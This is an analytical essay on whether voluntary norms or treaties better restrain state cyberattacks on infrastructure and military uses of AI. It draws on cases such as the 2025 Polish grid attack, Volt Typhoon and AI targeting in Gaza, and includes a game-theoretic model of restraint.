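The attack on Poland is the clearest test of the norm because Russia and Poland were not at war. On 29 and 30 December 2025, intruders disrupted about 30 wind, solar and heat-and-power sites and damaged some equipment beyond repair, though nobody lost power (The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026)). The security firms ESET and Dragos initially linked the attack, with medium confidence, to a group associated with the GRU. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reports that the UK and EU attributed it to the FSB's Centre 16. The change in attribution matters little to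 the norm, since both services belong to the Russian state.

The Polish attack also shows how much depends on defence. The Polish emergency response team, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*, said the intruders probably entered through remote-access devices that were exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. The operators could have fixed both weaknesses themselves, regardless of Russia's commitments.

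Norm (f) does not cover attackers who act without state involvement. On 2 December 2026, a pro-Russian group replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor while residents were using the site to follow power cuts. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) does not link the group to a government agency, so only norm (c), on the use of a state's territory, might apply.

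Accusers have mostly used general language about responsible behaviour or sovereignty, and penalties came months or years later, if at all. **AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder** describes accountability for breaches as lacking across UN bodies and Security Council agreement on cyberattacks as very difficult. Russia can veto any Council response to its own conduct. The norm may still have some effect, but it didn't stop repeated attacks on energy systems that governments attribute to a state that agreed to it.

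### Code left in place for later use

In May 2023 Microsoft, the United States and its closest intelligence partners described intrusions into American communications, energy, transport and water systems by a group called Volt Typhoon, which they linked to the Chinese state. US agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, because its targets did not fit ordinary spying. China denies this and has accused Washington of inventing the story. According to press reports in 2025, Chinese officials indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

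The outside evidence for the intrusions is strong, but their purpose is inferred. Officials faced the same difficulty after the 2015 pledge, when they found malware in American power grids and could not tell whether it was there to collect information or to shut systems down, because an intruder with the right access can do either.

Norm (f) does not clearly forbid such preparation, and major powers have a reason to leave it that way. American newspapers reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied it. RUSI's proposed norm against planting malware in peacetime would largely settle the question, but its wording leaves a gap, because Volt Typhoon used little malware and relied on stolen passwords and tools already on its victims' systems. A norm would have to cover unauthorised access kept in order to cause disruption, and victims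 would still struggle to prove that purpose.

### Military AI after 2023

Endorsing governments have published more about how they control military AI than Russia or China, but little of it can be traced to the endorsements. The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a month before the United States announced the Political Declaration. Britain issued its directive on dependable AI in November 2024, after endorsing the declaration, but the directive implemented a national policy from 2022. Russia endorsed none of the texts and told the CCW that its defence ministry had adopted its own concept in 2022 for weapons with AI. The United States has halved its operational testing office and allowed waivers of internal requirements, which weakens the practices it had asked other governments to adopt.

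Legal reviews cannot be compared, because states need not publish them. If a state began to review AI systems, outsiders could not tell from the public record whether it did so because it had endorsed a declaration, because a supplier had asked it to, or because its lawyers were worried.

**Ukraine.** Ukraine endorsed the Political Declaration and the A Coruña principles. Ukraine and Russia have both fielded drones that lock onto a target and steer themselves over the last part of the flight, so they can still hit it if the radio link is jammed. An operator usually chooses the target. However, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2023 that its Saker Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator, and Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets itself. Both sources have an interest in these claims, since the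 manufacturer sells the drone and Ukraine is at war with Russia. The documented evidence suggests that jamming has influenced both armies' choices much more than any declaration has.

**Gaza.** Israel endorsed the Political Declaration but not the call to action in The Hague. Its military has publicly described using an AI system called the Gospel to recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check every target independently. If the officers were right, the practice would be hard to reconcile with the declaration's call to guard against automation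 bias. But the declaration sets no minimum review time, and no outside body has seen the records that could settle the facts.

**Iran.** The United States led the Political Declaration, then opted out at A Coruña weeks before the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Its use of the Maven targeting system in Iran is documented, but the claim that an algorithm selected a school that American forces then hit remains an allegation. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* reports that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was "reportedly" based on high-resolution intelligence and real-time location analysis. This shows that planners had detailed data, but not that AI chose the target or that anyone skipped a check.

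Pearson doubts that agreements matter on the battlefield when the most powerful states openly sideline them. These three wars cannot show whether Pearson is right, because endorsers and non-endorsers differ in wealth, enemies and access to technology, and nobody knows how carefully any of them would have checked targets without the agreements. Armed forces could make a judgement possible by releasing a few figures after a campaign, such as the share of AI recommendations that officers rejected and the median time they took to decide, but no government has done so.

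### When a pledge holds

The 2015 pledge worked better than norm (f) partly because it was narrow. Prosecutors could point to civilian technology stolen from a named company and explain why no security exemption applied. Norm (f) takes its limits from international law, which states interpret differently, and the AI principles set no measurable limit. But the pledge's narrow wording also let China comply by directing its hackers at defence firms, and the word "knowingly" gave officials a reason to use contractors and ask them few questions.

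A credible penalty also mattered. In 2015 the United States had sanctions ready, and China had a lot of trade to lose. Criminal charges alone were weaker. In Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018), a FireEye analyst said an indictment might pause operations but probably wouldn't stop them. Governments that blamed Russia for the attacks of 2022 and 2025 had less left to threaten it with, because they had already imposed heavy sanctions over Ukraine.

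A government that makes such a promise must also be able to control its own hackers. Xi's centralisation may have made the 2015 pledge easier to keep, but FireEye doubted that the state directed all 72 groups to the same degree. RUSI thinks Beijing was unable or unwilling to restrain private thieves. A Hoover Institution paper adds that the blurred line between state and company in China makes the rule against commercial theft hard to apply even when the facts are known.

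These conditions are hypotheses more than findings because they rest largely on one partial success. The same case suggests a less flattering condition, since China may have given up operations it had already begun to see as harmful to its interests. The oral understanding between Washington and Beijing in November 2026, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, will be a harder test. Both governments command their own forces and could keep it, but they have published no common wording and neither has named a penalty for breaking it.

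## The case for incremental clarification and the case against

The US-China pledge of 2015 probably helped keep Chinese hacking low for a time, although no court could enforce it. The UN norm on critical infrastructure did not stop repeated attacks on power systems. Supporters of incremental clarification conclude from this record that states should make their voluntary rules more specific, while supporters of treaties conclude that the rules need legal force and a body to apply them.

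### The argument for gradual clarification

The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky argues for the gradual route in *International Humanitarian Law-Making and New Military Technologies* (2022). Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI weapons, mainly because the United States, China and Russia compete too hard to accept broad limits. The general argument has five premises:

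1. States have unequal capabilities, so they are unlikely to agree on new treaties.
2. Existing law already applies to new military technology.
3. Norms, state practice and technical standards can narrow the gaps in that law.
4. States can revise these instruments as the technology changes.
5. Some of them may later harden into binding law.

It follows that states should work on clarification now and leave general treaties for later.

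Chang does not accept every step. He thinks existing law is inadequate for AI weapons, and his version of gradual progress includes small treaties in which states ban the most dangerous uses outright, starting with autonomous control of nuclear weapons. He would add hotlines, voluntary standards for testing and for how operators work with machines, joint research modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and national laws with democratic oversight.

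Other writers defend the gradual route on grounds of timing. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who both worked on the *Tallinn Manuals*, point out that states have usually written treaties on new weapons only after using them for a while, because they first want to know what they would be giving up. The political scientist Martha Finnemore suggests starting with loose rules that reluctant governments can accept and tightening them once those governments' interests are clearer.

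### The case for a cyberwar convention

*Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2017) argues in detail for a treaty on cyber operations. The convention would cover only state-directed operations that use software as a weapon and aim to cause serious harm to people or vital assets. It would exclude spying and commercial theft. States could still possess cyberweapons, since nobody can reliably define one before its use, but the convention might forbid using them first or against certain targets.

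She thinks governments rely too much on threats to retaliate in kind. A government cannot show a rival which weakness it would exploit, because the rival would then repair it. Finding the culprit takes time, while a counterstrike meant to stop an attack has to be quick. Some defensive systems strike back automatically, so they could hit an innocent country's machines or turn an accident into a conflict. Slower punishment could still deter attackers who expect to be identified eventually. It would also give an accused state time to prove its innocence or offer compensation.

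A joint attribution body would therefore be central to the convention. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which provides for 337 monitoring facilities and a data centre in Vienna that analyses the results for every member. The body would let states without forensic experts attribute attacks. It would also make the findings of states that have such experts more credible, since few governments would accept one country's word after the Iraq war. Members would also agree which responses a breach justifies and authorise them together. A state that repeatedly let hackers use its territory could face countermeasures even if it had not directed the hackers.

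The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, yet its stations have recorded North Korea's nuclear tests. States could likewise set up a joint attribution body before any convention took effect. But seismometers can detect an explosion from outside the country that caused it, while the evidence of a cyber operation is in company logs and secret intelligence files. A joint body would depend on what companies and governments chose to hand over.

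Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also cites the biological and chemical weapons conventions as proof that states can control weapons that are easy to hide. The biological convention is a poor example, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. The chemical convention is a better one, although Syria joined in 2013 and still used sarin in 2017. Russia vetoed an extension for the investigators who had blamed Syria, but in June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let its own organisation identify those responsible. The convention thus gave the majority an institution that Russia could not block, whereas the UN cyber norms provide no such institution.

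She answers the usual objections to a convention as follows.

| Objection | Her reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could verify it | States would need to establish who used a weapon, not who owns one | Fairly well for major attacks; poorly for code that does no damage until later |
| Talks would take too long | States often adjust their conduct while they negotiate | Partly; the cybercrime convention took five years, but talks on autonomous weapons have lasted since 2014 |
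| Technology would outrun it | Bans on conduct age better than bans on tools, and parties can update technical lists | Well; the old bans on using poison and attacking the wounded still make sense |
| It is too early | States banned weapons of mass destruction in space in 1967, before anyone had stationed them there | Less well; more than 60 countries were already developing cyberweapons by 2015 |
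| Few states would join | Members would get help with defence, attribution and rebuilding after an attack | Better for weaker states than for the major powers |

### What critics hold against voluntary texts

Critics of the gradual route say it favours the strongest states, which can interpret vague terms to suit themselves. Human Rights Watch criticised the American directive on autonomous weapons on this ground in 2023, because it calls for "appropriate" human judgement without defining the term. The problem grows if state practice later becomes law. The International Court of Justice said in 1969 that the practice behind a new customary rule should include that of states whose interests are specially affected. A government that fields a weapon while others are still debating it can claim to be such a state, and so gain a larger say in the law that will govern the weapon.

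Voluntary texts also lack verification. Chang concedes that states are unlikely to open sensitive military software to inspectors, and he suggests new methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. An armed force might use one to show that a program is the version that passed a test, but it would still have to show that the weapon in the field was running that program. A treaty would face the same difficulty, so the lack of verification is a reason to prefer a treaty only if the treaty would bring better checks.

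Support for voluntary texts can disappear when governments change. The United States persuaded dozens of states to endorse its Political Declaration, then suspended work on it and stopped convening meetings without having to give notice. States also leave treaties, as the recent departures from the Mine Ban Treaty show, but a party leaving that treaty must give six months' notice, and its withdrawal does not take effect while it is at war.

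Finally, voluntary processes use up time that diplomats could spend negotiating. Just Security warns that the overlapping talks on military AI divide effort and may cause states to lose momentum. Meanwhile, armed forces keep fielding new systems. According to War on the Rocks, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. An earlier treaty would probably not have prevented this, because Russia would almost certainly not have joined. A treaty might have made components harder for Russia to buy, but it already obtains many parts despite sanctions.

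The ICRC's position falls between the two sides. It relies on existing law for cyber operations, and its *Humanitarian action in the digital age* states that nobody should use, or even develop, a weapon that cannot reliably distinguish military from civilian objects. It asks for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible because a general rule may be sound even if its users disagree about how much human control it requires.

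### Whether the premises hold

Unequal capabilities make treaties unlikely when they ask the leading states to surrender an advantage, as Russia and the United States showed at the CCW conference in November 2026. But inequality can help treaties that stop a capability from spreading. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Chang cites as a hopeful precedent, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires all other parties to give them up. The strong powers accepted it because it mainly restrained others. A ban on supplying autonomous weapons to armed groups might succeed for the same reason. The Associated Press reports that UNIDIR is starting work on the misuse of AI by such groups, which its director says already use it to plan and carry out operations.

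Hardly any state disputes that existing law applies to military AI. REAIM's Seoul text, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, affirms that it does, and *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, finds no significant opposition to this view. The note adds that states still have trouble regulating the development and use of military AI and establishing who is responsible.

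Chang argues that the law has a gap because current AI cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If he is right about the technology, the law already forbids attacks that depend on AI to make these judgments. His argument would therefore support testing and enforcement, since armed forces may break the law more often, but it would not show that a rule is missing. Claims about what AI cannot do also become outdated quickly.

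Even a system that works well raises harder questions about how long it may search on its own, how far a commander must understand it, and who answers for an error that nobody intended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni observes that with each treaty on a particular weapon, states judged that the general law was not enough. They made that judgement about poison gas and landmines, even though general rules on civilians also covered those weapons.

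Incremental clarification has had mixed results. UN experts made the norm on a state's territory much more usable when they said that notifying a government does not accuse it. But only 18 states had taken a side on the disputed meaning of "attack" by the end of 2025. *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper The National, calls the existing rules largely sound but says states have not agreed on interpretation, evidence and enforcement. Legal statements can supply the interpretation, but states need institutions to gather evidence and enforce the rules. The newspaper cites the United Arab Emirates, which said in August 2026 that it had stopped attacks on its aviation, energy and education sectors but did not name the attacker. The National attributes the omission to legal uncertainty, though the government may simply have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

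The claim that voluntary instruments are easy to revise is the weakest of the five. States have not changed the eleven cyber norms since 2015, whereas the parties to the chemical weapons convention have used its procedure for changing its technical lists. Chang's own example of a successful voluntary framework, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, also works by consensus. Russia is a member, and since the invasion of Ukraine several other members have introduced new export controls nationally because the group could not agree on them. How easily states can change a text thus depends more on their voting rule than on its legal status. A single government can revise its own policy quickly, but it can weaken the policy just as quickly, as the Pentagon's waivers show.

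Voluntary texts sometimes become law. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites that treaty as evidence for early negotiation, but a voluntary commitment prepared the way for it. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that affect other countries. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states adopted a binding convention on early notification that September. In both cases the non-binding text was specific, and the major powers wanted the rule.

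The cyber norms have not followed this path. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion article, treats the norm on the use of a state's territory as an application of due diligence, a binding duty in general international law. After eleven years of repeating the norm, states still disagree about whether it is law, and the UN experts wrote only that states "should" act. The article complains that nobody has applied the duty to the online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which it says have taken about $75 billion from victims since 2020.

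### Copying the cyber model for military AI

The cyber model combines existing law with voluntary norms, confidence-building measures and help for weaker states, under a UN forum that works by consensus. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, UNIDIR, September 2026) examines what military AI talks could learn from this model, covering convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

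The model has brought every UN member into the same discussion and kept it going through severe international crises. Hurel notes in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* that the last working group finished its talks early on the final day, but that states had heavily diluted the final text. Within weeks, Microsoft reported that hackers, some with links to the Chinese state, had used a previously unknown flaw in its SharePoint software to enter hundreds of organisations, including the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Copying files may not breach any of the eleven norms, so the episode is better evidence of how little they cover than of whether states obey them.

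Differences between the two fields limit what the model can offer. States carry out many of the cyber norms by protecting their own networks, which they want to do anyway and which makes them safer even if others cheat. A civilian whom a foreign army's software misidentifies as a fighter has no similar defence and depends on that army's restraint. Armies have their own reasons to test systems, since a weapon that misses its target is of little use, but they have less reason to accept slower targeting or fewer strikes.

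The cyber norms also deal mainly with peacetime, while the worst harm from military AI occurs in war. A list of peacetime norms would miss the questions about targeting that cause the most concern. But some peacetime conduct matters, including testing, exports and patrols near other countries' forces. A norm on exports could draw on the guidance that states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious cyber tools.

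Agreeing on norms could also take a long time. The first UN expert group on cyber security met in 2004, and the eleven norms came in 2015. If talks on military AI took as long from the first General Assembly resolution of December 2024, states would agree on norms in late 2035. States could save time by borrowing existing language, but the cyber talks were slow because governments disagreed, and borrowed wording does not remove disagreements.

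Some tools would transfer well, and states could adopt them without the consensus rule. A contact directory could list officials able to answer questions about autonomous vessels and aircraft. The rule that a notice is not an accusation would suit cases where a drone has strayed across a border. Each defence ministry could state on a checklist whether it retests a system after an update.

### Restraint as a repeated game

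In *The Monthly Roundup with Dr Gatra Priyandita*, Priyandita compares AI and cyber norms and remarks that states have less reason to hold back when others do not. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard model that makes this idea precise, but it simplifies by assuming only two states, fixed payoffs and an unforgiving form of punishment.

Suppose that each year two states choose whether to stay out of each other's power grids. The table shows what the first state gets.

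| | The other state holds back | The other state breaches |
|---|---|---|
| The first state holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| The first state breaches | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single year, each state does better by breaching, whatever the other does. Over many years, the threat of losing the other's restraint can make compliance the better choice. Let *q* be the chance that the other state detects a breach and responds by never cooperating again. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's.

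A breach gains T − R, or 2, immediately. With chance *q* it also costs R − P, or 2, in every later year. A loss next year counts for *w* times as much as a loss now, a loss the year after for *w* × *w*, and so on, and these weights add up to *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back therefore pays if

T − R ≤ q(R − P) × w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) and collecting the terms in *w* gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)).

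With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/(2 + 2*q*), which is 0.5 if the other state always catches and punishes a breach. If it does so one time in five, the required weight rises to about 0.83. Suppose a government discounts future benefits by 5% a year and sees a 15% chance each year that war or new technology will end the arrangement. Its weight is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, so it would hold back if breaches were always punished but breach if they were punished one time in five.

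The formula has no term for legal form, so a treaty matters in the model only if it changes *q* or the payoffs. In practice, *q* combines the chances that someone notices the operation, identifies the culprit, persuades others that the operation broke a rule, and imposes a penalty. The probabilities in the next table are assumed.

| Rule | Noticed | Culprit identified | Accepted as a breach | Punished | *q* | Weight needed |
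|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague norm, or vague treaty with no institutions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Clearly worded norm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Vague norm with joint attribution | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Clear treaty with joint attribution and agreed penalties | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Although each of the four steps is more likely than not, the chance that all four happen is only one in five. Clearer wording helps, but improving one step raises that chance much less than improving several. Voluntary arrangements could in principle cover the last row too, but states rarely commit in advance to joint penalties without a treaty. This is a good reason to want a treaty.

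A treaty could also make cheating less attractive. Ratification can turn a breach into a violation of domestic law, so officials may face courts or a hostile parliament. If that reduced the gain for breaching from 5 to 4, the weight needed at *q* = 0.2 would fall from 0.83 to 0.71, even without better detection.

The model also explains why the strongest states are hard to bind. Suppose a powerful state does fairly well without any agreement, so that P is 2 instead of 1. It then loses only 1 a year when cooperation ends, and at *q* = 0.2 it needs a weight of about 0.91. A penalty that restrains an ordinary state therefore fails to restrain this one. This result supports the first premise of the incrementalist argument, but it applies equally to voluntary norms.

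A state may also be punished by mistake, for a malfunction or for someone else's operation. If this happens with chance *f* in a year when the state has kept its word, and *q* is still the chance of punishment after a breach, the required weight for the original payoffs becomes 1/(1 + *q* − 2*f*). At *q* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1 the result is 1, so no government that cares less about next year than about this one would hold back. If a hotline and shared logs cut *f* to 0.02, the weight falls to about 0.86. Confidence-building measures can therefore make restraint possible even if they detect no breaches. They matter especially for military AI, because software faults will produce accidents that look like attacks.

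Real governments do not punish forever, and they also deal with each other on trade and many other matters. A milder penalty would make restraint harder to sustain, while adding a threat to trade could make it easier, as the sanctions threat of 2015 suggests. The calculation is useful for comparing rules but cannot predict what any particular government will do.

### Whether one route leads to the other

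Many specialists see no need to choose between voluntary rules and treaties. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), both at UNIDIR, describe binding law and voluntary measures as one set of tools, with norms and confidence-building measures supplementing the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* calls the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration "incubators" for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. This is evidence that one voluntary process can start another, though that is easier than producing a treaty.

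Treaty negotiations can also influence how states behave before a treaty is agreed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that states began to adjust their conduct during the long negotiations on the law of the sea and chemical weapons. The CCW experts' text of September 2026 may have a similar effect, since states can already use it as a guide to existing law whether or not it becomes a protocol.

Voluntary norms can take the place of a treaty. A government can try to end discussion of new law by citing existing principles as proof that none is needed. Voluntary norms are more likely to lead to law if their texts are specific enough to copy into a treaty and the states that write them don't rule out binding rules.

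Events over the next few years could support one side or the other.

| What to watch for | Which side it would favour |
|---|---|
| The Global Mechanism agrees how the norms apply to code left in foreign power grids | Clarification, because the question has real costs for major powers |
| A government changes an operation or a weapon and publicly cites a voluntary text as the reason | Clarification |
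| More states, including rivals, publish converging views on what counts as a cyber "attack" | Clarification |
| The Nairobi summit of April 2027 adopts more specific principles with more than 35 endorsements | Clarification, more strongly if the United States returns |
| Leading states keep dropping voluntary commitments after a change of government | A treaty |
| A treaty that the major powers stay out of leads manufacturers or buyers elsewhere to change their conduct | A treaty, even without the major powers |
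| States that distrust each other routinely share evidence under the cybercrime convention | A treaty, because it would show that rivals can carry out binding duties on ICT |

Another resolution reaffirming that international law applies would not be evidence for either side, since states have agreed to such statements for years without settling the disputed cases. A treaty signed only by states that neither make nor buy autonomous weapons would also be uninformative at first, because its members would have nothing to give up.
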